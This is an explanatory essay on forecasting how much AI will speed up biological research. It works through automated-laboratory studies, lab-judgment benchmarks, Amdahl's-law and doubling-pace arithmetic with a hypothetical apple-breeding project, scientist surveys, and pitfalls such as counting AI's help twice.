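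CRISPR itself shows how long it can take to understand a system after finding it. Japanese researchers noticed its odd repeats in 1987, but experiments didn't show that bacteria use them to fight off viruses until 2007. That 20-year gap is a poor guide to how long the new system will take, because few people were studying CRISPR for much of that time.

Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on CRISPR, told the Innovative Genomics Institute that in many organisms 40 to 80 percent of genes code for proteins whose function nobody knows. Faster searches will find more such proteins, but AI can also help explain them. By comparing protein shapes predicted by AI, researchers in the study Doudna was describing learned how part of the CRISPR family had evolved and found new editing tools. This worked because they had a well-understood family to compare with, and it will be less help with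 a protein that resembles nothing anyone has studied.

### From a small virus to a whole organism

ΦX174 has 11 genes, while *E. coli*, the bacterium it infects, has more than 4,000. Woolfson's *A new form of life has just been designed in a lab* compares the AI-designed phages to the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, which flew for twelve seconds in 1903, 28 years before two aviators flew round the world in about eight days. Woolfson argues that if AI can design a virus's genome, designing an ant's or a penguin's "becomes principally a matter of scale". But Woolfson concedes that biologists would first have to understand genomes considerably better, because the properties of living things emerge from interactions among their parts.

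Some simple arithmetic shows why scale matters so much. Suppose a genome has *n* parts that must all work, and each part that AI designs works with probability *p*, independently of the others. The whole genome then works with probability

*p*^*n*.

If each part works 75% of the time, a genome of ten parts works about 6% of the time, close to the rate for the phages. A genome of 100 parts would work about three times in ten trillion. To keep the success rate at 5%, each part would have to work 97% of the time in a genome of 100 parts and 99.7% of the time in one of 1,000.

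The assumptions are crude. Designers can leave most of a natural genome alone, which puts far fewer parts at risk, but parts that work separately can fail together. The arithmetic still matters for forecasting. For a genome of 1,000 parts, raising *p* from 97% to 99.7% would look like a small improvement in any test of single parts, yet it would raise the chance that the whole genome works from about one in 17 trillion to one in 20. Years of failure with large genomes would therefore be weak evidence that success was still far off, and tests of the parts would give earlier warning.

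Published results fit the idea that larger designs can depart less from nature. Chan and colleagues describe working AI-designed enzymes that share as little as 31% of their sequence with natural ones. They also report that 97% of one set of AI-designed peptides (very short chains of amino acids) acted against microbes as intended. The AI-designed phages had to stay more than 90% similar to known viruses, and even so only about 5% worked.

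The large genomes of complex organisms also fold into separate neighbourhoods, which a small virus lacks. The boundaries between these neighbourhoods help control which genes are active. *Probing 3D Chromatin Structure Awareness in Evo2 DNA Language Model* (2026) tested whether Evo 2, the newer of the two Evo models, could fill in a missing boundary when given the natural DNA on both sides. The typical result scored 0.41 for how well it kept neighbourhoods apart, compared with 0.59 for the natural version. Some attempts worked almost as well as the natural boundary, while others separated the neighbourhoods poorly. These scores came from a computer model, and even the best attempts have not yet been tested in living cells.

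Few groups are using AI to design whole genomes so far. CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society that indexes research, counted 88 publications on AI-assisted DNA design, only eight of which dealt with whole genomes or chromosomes. CAS warns against inferring a growth rate from such small numbers.

A shortage of data may limit AI as much as the size of the genome does. Evo 2 was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA, and the phage designs drew on the genomes of more than two million other phages. Claude's binders are a partial test of how AI performs with less data. Most of the 15 targets were standard ones that many groups had studied. Anthropic chose two from recent competitions so that Claude could not rely on published successes, and Claude found binders for both. It did much worse against BBF-14, an invented protein with no natural counterpart, finding just three binders,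 none of them strong. But its only complete failure, with none of 90 designs confirmed to bind, was against a bacterial protein that laboratories use routinely and whose smooth surface gives a binder little to hold.

Claude can evidently handle a new target if it is an ordinary protein, because what biologists have learned about other proteins still applies. Comparable knowledge is largely missing for mirror molecules and other subjects with little data. Better software can make up for some of the missing data, but the rest has to come from new experiments, so the pace of AI progress in these areas depends partly on how fast laboratories can produce it.

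## How much faster do automated laboratories get results?

In an automated laboratory, a program chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, instruments measure the result, and the program uses that measurement to choose the next experiment. King calls a laboratory "self-driving" only if software both chooses the experiments and interprets them; robots working through a list written by people are ordinary automation.

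The loop is much older than today's chatbots. Jan Żytkow and colleagues first connected an AI program directly to laboratory equipment in 1990. Adam, the robot scientist that King built, tested its own hypotheses about yeast genes in the 2000s, and its successor, Eve, searched for early drug candidates. In 2020, a team at the University of Liverpool reported that a mobile robot had done 688 experiments in eight days, or 86 a day, in an ordinary chemistry laboratory. It searched for mixtures that use light to make hydrogen from water, and the best it found were six times as active as the ones it started with.

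More recently, researchers have let language models choose what to try. Earlier programs searched among options people had listed in advance, but a language model can also read papers and suggest ingredients nobody had listed. People still set the goal and supply the tools, according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), and the robots need as much engineering as before.

A laboratory like this can do more experiments a week. It can also choose them better, so that a project needs fewer. Some simple arithmetic shows how differently these two gains affect the date of a result. Suppose a project needs *r* rounds of *n* experiments each. The laboratory can set up *c* experiments a day, and after each round everyone waits *w* days for cells to grow. The project takes

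*r* × (*n*/*c* + *w*) days.

A project that needs ten rounds of 100 experiments, with a 14-day wait after each round, would take 240 days if a team set up ten experiments a day and 141 days if robots set up 1,000 a day. The robots set up experiments 100 times as fast, but the project finishes only 1.7 times as fast. A team working by hand would need only 120 days if it chose its experiments well enough to finish in five rounds.

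A third gain is that projects need fewer people. This doesn't change anything in the formula, but it lets more projects run at once and lets people start projects they couldn't have staffed before.

### GPT-5 in a robotic laboratory

In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that builds robotic laboratories and rents out time on them, published an unusually detailed test of the loop. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes how they connected the AI model GPT-5 to Ginkgo's laboratory in Boston to improve a method of making proteins without growing living cells. Biologists instead use a mixture containing the protein-making machinery of cells they have broken open. The method is quick, but the mixture is expensive and has many interacting ingredients. GPT-5 had to find the mixture that made a standard test protein, which glows green, at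 the lowest cost per gram.

GPT-5 chose the ingredients and the amounts. A checking program rejected any design that the robots could not carry out. The robots then mixed the ingredients on plastic trays, kept them warm, usually for 20 hours, and measured the glow. GPT-5 analysed the measurements, wrote notes interpreting them, and designed the next round. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the robots tested about 36,000 mixtures over six months, 29,527 of them in the six main rounds. Only two of the 480 trays in those rounds had serious design errors. According to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, GPT-5 once included so many ingredients in a design that it specified a negative amount of water.

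The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram. That was 40% less than the cheapest published method, from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford University, which had cost $698. The yield also rose by 27%.

Smith and colleagues describe people doing much more than preparing, loading and unloading materials, although they write that the human role was mostly limited to those tasks. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions the robots followed. After the first round, they changed several solutions because the robots were dispensing them unevenly. They also bought ingredients GPT-5 had suggested, and halfway through they improved the two most expensive materials, the cell extract and the DNA.

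Before the fourth round, the team also gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis software and the Stanford group's paper, and performance then jumped. Because these changes came at about the same time, nobody can tell how much of the jump came from GPT-5's reasoning rather than from better materials or from reading about the previous record. Before it saw the paper, though, GPT-5 had suggested several of the ingredients that made the Stanford mixture cheap.

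### What does the 40% measure?

The 40% reduction is in the cost per gram of one protein, compared with the $698 published by the Stanford group, a different laboratory. Each laboratory prepared its own cell extract and DNA, so some of the difference may come from their materials.

The $422 figure also came from small tubes that people filled by hand. In the robots' trays, where less oxygen reaches the mixture, the same recipe yielded about a tenth as much protein. The team also tried another of its top recipes on 12 different proteins and detected nine, but only six showed up on a standard, less sensitive test. OpenAI lists the reliance on one protein and one production system among the study's limitations, along with the need for experienced people to handle materials and improve procedures. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the limitations "significant".

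A lower cost can bring discoveries forward if a laboratory is limited by money. At $422 a gram, the same budget buys about 65% more protein than at $698, which allows more tests. A laboratory that has enough protein but is waiting for something else gains no time. Converting the 40% cost reduction into a speed-up would require knowing how long people, or a simpler search program, would have taken to reach $422 with the same robots, and the study reports no such comparison.

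OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reported that GPT-5 had made a common procedure for copying DNA 79 times as efficient. That figure refers to yield, and the procedure may still take just as many days.

In the Ginkgo study, GPT-5 took about an hour per cycle to analyse the data and propose new experiments, Scientific American reports. That adds up to about six hours over the six main rounds, so making GPT-5 ten times faster would have saved less than a day of the six-month project. The reactions took at least 20 hours a round in most cases, or five days in total if every tray could have run at once. The paper doesn't break down the rest of the time, but it must have included moving hundreds of trays through shared machines, preparing materials, buying ingredients and fixing problems.

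The work sped up as the team gained experience. The first three rounds used 242 trays and took about four months, while the last three used 238 and took two months, so the measured speed depends on the starting point. Scientific American attributes all 36,000 tests to two months of work instead of the six months in the paper, which makes the laboratory look three times as fast.

### More experiments a week

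Automation has increased the number of experiments. Ginkgo's robots averaged about 1,400 mixtures a week, and OpenAI estimates that automated laboratories can run thousands of reactions in the time a human team might run dozens. Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* that the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, where robots make new materials for batteries and other uses, works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher.

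These figures probably overstate the gain for biology as a whole, because researchers choose quick, clear experiments to demonstrate automation. The green protein is a popular test because its signal is fast and unmistakable. In November 2026, an international group published AI Scientists' Last Exam, in which seven AI models ran 4,079 real experiments in two automated laboratories. The group chose simple chemistry, such as mixing liquids to match a colour, because it is cheap and gives fast feedback, as DeepTech深科技's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026) explains. Each experiment took about 11 minutes, while one that requires growing cells for two weeks takes about 1,800 times as long.

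Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts biomedicine with mathematics. For many mathematical problems, a program can check a candidate answer almost instantly and at almost no cost, so AI can generate huge numbers of candidates and keep the best. In biomedicine, each test is slow and costly and settles only part of the question. AI's recent success in mathematics is therefore a poor guide to how fast laboratories will get results.

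### Better choice of experiments

A laboratory that can test 36,000 mixtures can tolerate many poor choices, but good choices matter much more when each experiment takes weeks. Several tests published in 2026 measured how well AI makes the decisions that scientists face.

The most direct test is *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), from a company called Gamow Labs. *LabBench* took 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories in drug discovery and genomics. It gave AI agents everything the laboratory knew at the time, but not what it did next, and scored their answers against a checklist based on what the laboratory decided. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria.

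The agents were better at understanding old experiments than at choosing new ones. They met 47% of the criteria for identifying what something was, but 21% of those for choosing, committing or ranking. Thirteen criteria concerned which experiment should come first, and no agent met any of them. In one task, a compound that killed cells also set off a strong early signal in them, and nobody knew whether the signal caused the deaths. Four of the five agents designed the experiment that could settle this but ranked it second instead of first.

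Reilly and colleagues then added a one-sentence hint to five tasks in which every agent had got the main decision wrong. The hints pointed to evidence GPT-6 Astra already had, without giving the answer. With them, GPT-6 Astra got all five decisions right. This suggests that the missing skill is knowing what to pay attention to. If so, scores could rise quickly once developers find a way to train that skill. But whoever wrote the hints had to know which evidence mattered, and a scientist at the frontier of a field has nobody who can provide such hints.

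*TwinLab-Bench* (2026) found a similar weakness by having AI models design experiments on simulated copies of real laboratories. The best model averaged under 50 points out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5's most common experimental error was accepting an explanation without running a test that could distinguish it from the alternatives.

Adapting a known procedure is a more routine kind of judgment. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, August 2026) compared published procedures with versions that scientists had modified for their own experiments, and turned the differences into 149 tasks. Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available credit, and the eight other models earned between 34% and 47%. The models did better on tasks that required reasoning from evidence to a conclusion than on tasks that required tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain by practice and find hard to write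 down.

In November, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, 100 tasks that require reading the raw and often messy results of routine experiments. GPT-6 Astra scored 66.7%, up from 43.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to DeepTech深科技. It still made basic mistakes. When asked to count the microbial colonies on a dish, it missed some, mistook empty spots for colonies, and gave a total about 12% too high.

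| Test | What the AI has to do | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| BioBasicsBench | Read raw results | 66.7% |
| BenchBench-Protocol | Adapt a published procedure | 59.2% |
| TwinLab-Bench | Design experiments in a simulated laboratory | under 50 out of 100 |
| LabBench | Choose what to do next | 40.8% |

Scores fall as tasks move from reading results to deciding what to do, though the tests differ in grading and difficulty. The gap between 47% and 21% within LabBench is better evidence of this pattern.

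None of these scores shows how AI compares with a scientist. Sivakumar and colleagues did not have scientists take their test, and they deliberately chose difficult tasks. LabBench gives credit for matching what one laboratory did, which may not have been the best choice. Written tests also can't show whether an AI model's advice would work in the laboratory.

AI Scientists' Last Exam avoids that last problem by using real equipment, and the results were worse than simulations had suggested. GPT-5.5 scored about 91 out of 100 at finding recipes in a simulated laboratory and about 16 in the real ones. None of the 54 attempts at the hardest recipes succeeded, though most tasks allowed only 12 rounds of experiments. The organisers also tampered with the equipment partway through some runs so that it dispensed slightly wrong amounts. The models got back on target in 12 of 20 such runs. Claude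 detected a change but kept mixing measurements from before and after it until the final round. Gemini, which had been the best at finding recipes, did not recover in any of its three runs.

AI models in late 2026 evidently need help to choose experiments well, but this could change quickly. The 23-point gain on BioBasicsBench was between two models from the same company.

### Fewer people at the bench

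Automation can remove much of the manual work, but it still requires skilled people. The Ginkgo paper has 52 authors, though many of them presumably built or ran a platform that others can now rent. At the A-Lab, robots work through the night, but a jammed rack or a spilled sample stops them. A graduate student then gets an alert and tries to fix the problem from bed, using the laboratory's cameras.

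Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* (October 2026) describes a similar system, whose agents control laboratory robots and have found proteins that bind tightly to cancer targets. Before each step, software checks the plan against a constantly updated digital model of the workbench to catch problems such as a container that doesn't fit. But Google stresses that the system is a research prototype, according to 张's *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (2026). Scientists still review the molecules, check the plans and watch the robots.

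Wider access to experiments may matter more than faster results. In March 2026, Ginkgo opened its robotic laboratory to outside researchers, with prices starting at $39 a run. A small group can now order experiments without buying robots or hiring laboratory staff, but it still has to know what to order. Researchers have run trials on the separate question of whether AI can make up for a beginner's lack of skill.

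### What stays slow

Robots can monitor 1,000 dishes of cells at once, but the cells don't grow any faster. Reilly and colleagues call this growth time "irreducible" and note that each experiment uses up weeks and materials. Chemists can sometimes choose a faster reaction, but a biologist who wants to know what happens to an animal after six months generally has to wait six months.

Supplies and repairs add delays that are harder to predict. A laboratory running around the clock uses materials quickly, and the A-Lab stops when an ingredient runs out. GPT-5 suggested various enzymes for the protein mixture, but the team left most of them out because nobody sold them. Ginkgo's robots also had queues, and when the laboratory was busy, some trays stayed warm for up to 30 hours instead of the intended 20.

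Machines can also fail without stopping. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures, gradual drift, contamination and mixed-up samples among the problems of automated biology. In a fast loop, a false reading can misdirect many later experiments before anyone notices it. Google's agents once appeared to have found a better molecule for recognising a muscle protein, but a control experiment, which checks for a false signal, showed that the molecule did not recognise the protein. The agents changed their approach only because of this control, and did better in the next round.

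Confirming a discovery can take far longer than making it. In 2023, the A-Lab's scientists reported in *Nature* that their robots had made dozens of new materials within days. Sisson reports that outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. The paper later needed a correction. Any estimate of the speed of automated science based on the original announcement would have included disputed results.

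### Who is reporting the speed?

Most of this evidence comes from companies with something to sell. OpenAI sells access to its models, Ginkgo sells laboratory time, and the improved protein mixture is now on the market. *Cradle's CEO on the AI agent boom* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have also launched or upgraded products for scientists within about 18 months.

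Their interests differ. A company selling AI models or robots benefits from impressive results, but Gamow Labs sells data for improving AI at laboratory decisions, so a low score on LabBench helps it advertise that data. Benchling, the company behind BenchBench-Protocol, sells software to laboratories and has its own AI products. In *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, its president, Singhal, writes that "knowing biology and doing biology are different things", and Benchling hopes to help close that gap.

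None of these companies has published a timed comparison of an automated laboratory and a good human team working from the same starting point to the same confirmed result, which is the evidence a forecaster would most like to see.

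## If AI speeds up part of the work, how much sooner does the result arrive?

Without timed comparisons of whole projects, forecasters have to calculate a new completion date from what they know about the parts, using simple arithmetic that sometimes gives surprising results.

In a hypothetical, harmless project, breeders want an apple that stays crisp for a year. At today's pace, they need 20 years. For five of those years, they can only wait for young trees to bear fruit. They spend the other 15 on work that AI can help with, such as choosing parent trees and analysing measurements.

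### When part of the work gets faster

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the new length of a job when only part of it speeds up. Let *p* be the share of the old time that AI can shorten, and *s* the speed-up for that share. Then

new time = old time × ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

In the apple project, *p* is three quarters, because AI can speed up 15 of the 20 years of work. If AI makes that part ten times as fast, it takes 1.5 years instead of 15. The other five years are waiting, which AI doesn't shorten, so the apple arrives after 6.5 years and could not arrive in less than five however fast the AI was.

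| Share of the 20 years that speeds up | Twice as fast | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 years | 11 years | 10.1 years | 10 years |
| 75% | 12.5 years | 6.5 years | 5.2 years | 5 years |
| 95% | 10.5 years | 2.9 years | 1.2 years | 1 year |

When AI already does three quarters of the work ten times as fast, speeding up that same part to a hundred times saves little more than a year. Extending the tenfold speed-up to 95% of the work saves more than three and a half years. News that AI can help with a new step therefore often matters more than news that it has become faster at something it already did well.

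The essay *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* applies the law to reading the literature and forming hypotheses. If these tasks take 5% of a project, doing them 100 times as fast saves less than 5% of the time, or about one year in 20. The essay also counts peer review among the slow steps, since revisions can take years. But a forecaster estimating when a dangerous result will arrive should leave peer review out, because the result exists before a journal publishes it.

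Amdahl's law holds only if the slow part stays the same, which makes it less reliable over decades. If a computer model learned to predict from a seedling's DNA whether its fruit would be crisp, the breeders could skip most of the wait for seedlings to bear fruit. AlphaFold made much of the experimental work of finding protein shapes unnecessary, though in 2016 a forecaster might well have listed it as work that nobody could shorten.

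The law also assumes that the steps happen one after another. If the breeders could do all their other work while the trees grew, they would have the apple in 5 years instead of 6.5 with the tenfold speed-up. AI can also reduce the time saved by adding work that was not in the original plan, such as checking its output.

### When the pace keeps rising

A single speed-up figure suits a tool that stays the same, but AI keeps improving. Suppose the pace of the breeders' work doubles every three years, and assume for now that all 20 years of the work speed up, including the waiting.

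The breeders start at today's pace, reach twice that pace after three years and four times today's pace after six years. Because the pace rises continuously, they get through about 4.3 years' worth of work in the first three years and 8.7 in the next three. The remaining seven years' worth takes them another year and a half, so the apple arrives after about 7.5 years.

In general, if *W* is the work that remains, in years at today's pace, and *d* is the number of years the pace takes to double, the result arrives after

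*d* × log₂(1 + 0.693 × *W*/*d*) years,

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. The three-year doubling time is invented, but slower growth also makes a large difference. If the pace doubles every six years, the 20 years become about 10.4. If it doubles only every ten years, they become about 12.5.

Most of the gain comes late in the work. With a three-year doubling time, the breeders take 5.2 years to do the first half and 2.3 years to do the second. An official who checks after three years will find them only 1.3 years ahead of the original schedule and could easily conclude that AI has made little difference.

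The growth may also stop. If the pace doubles once, over the first three years, and then stays at that level, the project takes about 10.8 years. A forecaster therefore has to judge how long AI will keep improving, as well as how fast.

Suppose, more realistically, that nobody can shorten the five years of waiting, but the pace of the other work still doubles every three years. The completion date then depends on when the waiting comes.

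| Apple project, pace doubling every three years | Years until the result |
|---|---|
| All the work speeds up | 7.5 |
| Five years of waiting come first | 8.2 |
| Five years of waiting come last | 11.5 |

If the trees have to grow before anything else can start, AI improves while the breeders wait. They then do the other 15 years' worth of work in 3.2 years, starting at 3.2 times today's pace and getting faster. If the wait comes last, perhaps because they must test the finished variety in an orchard, they start the other work at today's pace and spend 6.5 years on it. They then wait five years, which even much faster AI can't shorten.

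A slow step at the start can mislead anyone watching the project. After five years, the breeders would be exactly on the old schedule, which would show 15 years of work left, but they would be only 3.2 years from finishing. A slow step at the end is easier for officials to handle, because they can see the project reach it and know that some years remain.

### What scientists report so far

Scientists report much smaller gains than these examples assume. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and they put most of that time back into research.

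We can turn this into a date by assuming that a scientist works 45 hours a week, does only research, and spends all the time saved on more research. Work that used to take 45 hours now takes 38, so the pace rises by about 18% and 20 years of work takes about 17 years.

That figure could be too optimistic. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Codreanu told Hall that 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. If the seven hours don't already account for this checking, subtracting a quarter of them would raise the estimate from 17 years to nearly 18. Hall also notes that the survey recruited people through online panels, which may attract frequent AI users. The scientists also estimated the hours themselves.

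It could also be too cautious, since scientists do much besides research. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of a study by Anthropic, reports that other duties such as teaching and reviewing take an estimated 63% of researchers' time. In a 45-hour week, that leaves about 16.5 hours for research. Seven more hours would increase research time by more than 40%, cutting 20 years to about 14. The survey also asked about people's time, so it could miss the effect of a tool that makes a months-long experiment unnecessary.

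Neither calculation accounts for time spent waiting. Saving an hour of desk work brings a result sooner only if that work was holding the project up, and many projects are waiting for experiments. In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, about 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about a quarter said theirs had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the previous two years to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection.

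A growing backlog means people are producing ideas faster than they can test them. If a laboratory can test ten ideas a year, a list of 200 won't lead to a result any sooner than a list of 50, unless the longer list contains better ideas and somebody can pick them out. The scientists also reported a tilt toward safer questions, which could make an early breakthrough less likely. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating the coming wave of AI-generated ideas the biggest question AI agents raise for policymakers and science funders.

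Automated laboratories could clear some of the backlog. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, told Hall that these laboratories can still run only limited kinds of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that animal experiments are much harder to automate.

### Which parts of research use AI most?

Records of how scientists use AI give some idea of the value of *p* in Amdahl's law. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions with Claude and the company's coding tool, Claude Code. According to PyTorchKR, data analysis takes about 28% of the time researchers spend on research, and data gathering about 29%. Analysis accounted for 34% of the sessions with Claude, but data gathering only about 12%, and people hardly used Claude for physical tasks.

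If AI made all data analysis ten times as fast and changed nothing else, a result 20 years away would arrive in 15. Writing and communication take another 16% of research time and made up about a third of the Claude sessions. Much of that work comes after the result, so speeding it up mostly gets the paper published sooner.

OpenAI found a similar pattern. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's AI use. They warn that gains in some tasks may do little for overall scientific progress if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks.

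These records are an imperfect measure of *p*. People may use AI because it is convenient, even if it saves little time. Anthropic also used AI to sort the sessions, and PyTorchKR reports that in a test on artificial transcripts, the AI chose the right task 69% of the time. The broad categories are more reliable, since the results barely changed when Anthropic kept only the sessions classified with the highest confidence.

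Anthropic also used an economic model to estimate how much AI might increase research output. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that widespread use of today's AI could multiply output by 1.41 in chemistry and by about two in statistics and computing. If AI did everything except the physical work, output could multiply by 15 to 16 in some computational fields, but only by three to four in laboratory sciences, where physical work takes about 40% of researchers' time. Anthropic presents these figures as scenarios that depend on its assumptions, not as forecasts.

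The laboratory figure is higher than Amdahl's law would allow for a single project. If 40% of the time goes to physical work that AI doesn't speed up, the speed-up is at most 1/0.4, or 2.5. The figure is probably higher because Anthropic's model measures how much research a fixed budget buys, and money saved on desk work can pay for more laboratory work. A field could then produce three times as many results a year without any single experiment finishing sooner. Anyone who uses such a figure to bring a date forward is assuming that the extra work can go into the project in question.

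### Could decades of progress fit into a few years?

The case for much larger speed-ups depends on AI that does not exist yet. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

The total amount of human thinking that goes into research grows by less than 5% a year. The paper estimates that AI developers can run about 25 times as many copies of a near-frontier model each year, because each copy needs about a tenth of the computing it needed the year before and the available computing grows about 2.5 times. At that rate, AI that did 1% as much research thinking as all human scientists would match them in under a year and a half, and do 25 times as much as they do a year after that. The paper treats this as a low estimate because the models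 also get smarter.

It is much less certain that this much extra thinking would increase results by a similar amount. Forethought's paper says that progress would speed up most in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computational biology, and less where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. The "century in a decade" is therefore a claim about technology as a whole, and a forecaster who applies it to a particular laboratory project needs a further argument that the project would speed up as much.

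For the apple, a tenfold pace would turn 20 years into two if it applied to everything. If the trees still took five years, the answer would be the same 6.5 years as before. Optimists and sceptics about laboratory science disagree mainly about whether slow steps like this can be shortened. Optimists can argue that AI would do a huge amount of thinking, some of it about ways round slow steps. Forethought's paper also predicts that industry will expand very rapidly, which could mean many more robots and laboratories. Sceptics can reply that more laboratories don't make a tree grow faster, and that finding a way round a slow step usually takes slow experiments too.

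Anthropic wrote in *Introducing our Science Blog* (2026) that it was starting to see the early stages of a "compressed 21st century", with decades of scientific progress in a few years. The phrase comes from an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Although he stands to gain from high expectations of AI, he lists the main obstacles in biology in the same essay as "data, the speed of the physical world, and intrinsic complexity". Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* quotes this passage and adds that fitting 50 to 100 years of biology into five or ten would require much faster experiments and better data.

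| Assumption | What happens to 20 years of work |
|---|---|
| Seven hours saved in a 45-hour week | about 17 years |
| Anthropic's scenario for chemistry with today's AI | about 14 years |
| Anthropic's scenario for laboratory sciences, with AI doing all non-physical work | 5 to 7 years |
| Tenfold pace, but five years that nobody can shorten | 6.5 years |
| Tenfold pace for everything | 2 years |

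The Anthropic rows are based on the assumption that a rise in output shortens this project in proportion. Only the first row comes from scientists' reports of what AI has already done for them, so it is a reasonable guide to the next year or two. It is a poor guide to 2040 because it would hold until then only if AI stayed roughly as useful as it is today.

### If AI stopped changing in kind

*To what extents will currently-shaped AI speed up biology research?* (TsviBT, 2026), a November post on the online forum LessWrong, takes a position between the survey and Forethought. TsviBT supposes that AI progress tapers off, either because governments regulate it strictly or because the technology reaches a plateau. In this scenario, AI can still become faster, more reliable and more knowledgeable, and developers can train it for new jobs such as robotics, but it does not gain fundamentally new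 abilities.

TsviBT then separates biological work that such AI would speed up by a factor of 10, 100 or more from work it would speed up only a bit, such as designing novel experiments and reaching a conceptual understanding. TsviBT offers these as personal thoughts and asks experts for their opinions. The LabBench results fit the division, since even the best agents were poor at choosing the next experiment. Speed was not the obstacle there, because Reilly and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored almost the same, although GPT-6 Astra took a median of five minutes per decision and Claude Opus 5.5 took 35.

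A breakdown like TsviBT's fits easily into Amdahl's law, since one can divide each share of the work by its own speed-up and add the results. Suppose 40% of a 20-year project goes 100 times as fast, 30% goes ten times as fast, and the remaining 30% goes 1.5 times as fast. The three parts then take about one month, seven months and four years, for a total of about 4.7 years.

Some errors in these speed-up estimates change the total much more than others. If the hundredfold speed-up should have been tenfold, the total rises only from 4.7 years to 5.4. If the last part goes three times as fast instead of 1.5 times, the total falls to 2.7 years. A forecaster should therefore put most effort into estimating the speed-up for the work that AI helps with least, where a small difference can move the date by years.

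### Counting AI twice

All these calculations start from an estimate of how long the work would take without further help from AI. If the experts who made it already allowed for AI's help, dividing their estimate by a speed-up counts that help twice.

Suppose an expert thinks a project needs 40 years of work at today's pace, but expects AI to double the pace and so says "20 years". An official who has read that AI will double the pace hears only the final number and halves it to ten. Both have the same view of AI, but the official's date is ten years too early. A restriction based on it would also start ten years too early and could block a decade of useful research.

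This mistake is becoming easier to make. In the survey by Liao and colleagues, 98% of respondents expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their own field. Experts who give a date today have probably allowed for some speed-up, whether or not they mention it, and they have likely allowed for very different amounts. Radar Digital reports that about 40% of the 528 researchers Anthropic surveyed thought AI would be able to carry out entire research projects independently by 2030, while 16% thought it never would. Averaging experts' dates would mix different forecasts about AI into one number.

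An estimate also reflects the tools scientists were using when they made it. One from 2024 already accounts for the large improvement in protein design in 2023, so only later gains are a reason to shorten it. Forethought's paper compares future progress with progress at "roughly the same rate" as over the last century, so its tenfold figure applies only to an estimate that assumes that rate.

The simplest way to avoid misreading an estimate is to ask experts for two numbers: how long the remaining work would take at today's pace, and what pace they expect. Anyone who later changes their mind about AI can then change only the second number. With an old estimate, it may be too late to ask. The best an official can do then is calculate one date assuming the estimate already included a speedup from AI and another assuming it didn't, and plan for the range between them.

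### Mistaking one task for a whole field

AlphaFold sped up the search for protein shapes, but drug development did not speed up nearly as much. Innovation Growth Lab's *AI and science are colliding* describes a study that looked for AlphaFold's effects on later innovation. The lab suggests two reasons why transformative effects had yet to appear: five years may not have been long enough to see them, and AlphaFold 2 covers "only a narrow slice" of the research and development involved.

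If the effect is small because AI helps with only a narrow part of the work, it will stay small until AI helps with the rest. If five years was too short for the full effect to appear, some of it is still to come, and a forecaster who treats its absence as proof that the tool doesn't matter will put the date too late. The lab expects larger effects from AI that handles several related tasks and from software that connects it to the rest of the work, including automated laboratories.

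AI may speed up a field overall without speeding up a particular project in it. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) finds that AI helps individual scientists have more impact while science as a whole concentrates on fewer subjects. Work on popular subjects could then speed up while work on neglected ones slows down because people leave them, and an average speed-up for biology would be wrong for both.

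### Cheaper work draws in more people

The apple calculation assumes that the same breeders do the same project with better tools. But when research becomes cheaper and easier, people who could not have attempted it before may start.

In August 2026, staff at Citrini Research, a firm that writes about investments, used Claude to design proteins. *Citrini Therapeutics* (Citrini, 2026) describes how the model ran more than 300 AI agents overnight and sent the finished designs to a laboratory for testing without further instructions. The firm had Anthropic's help and access to an internal model, so its experience is weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could do.

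Adding people can bring a date forward in two ways. They can divide the work, although this doesn't shorten waiting periods. They can also make separate attempts, and the date that matters for a restriction is when the first attempt succeeds. If one team of apple breeders has a 5% chance of succeeding within ten years, the chance that at least one of ten such teams working independently succeeds in that time is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, even though no team works faster.

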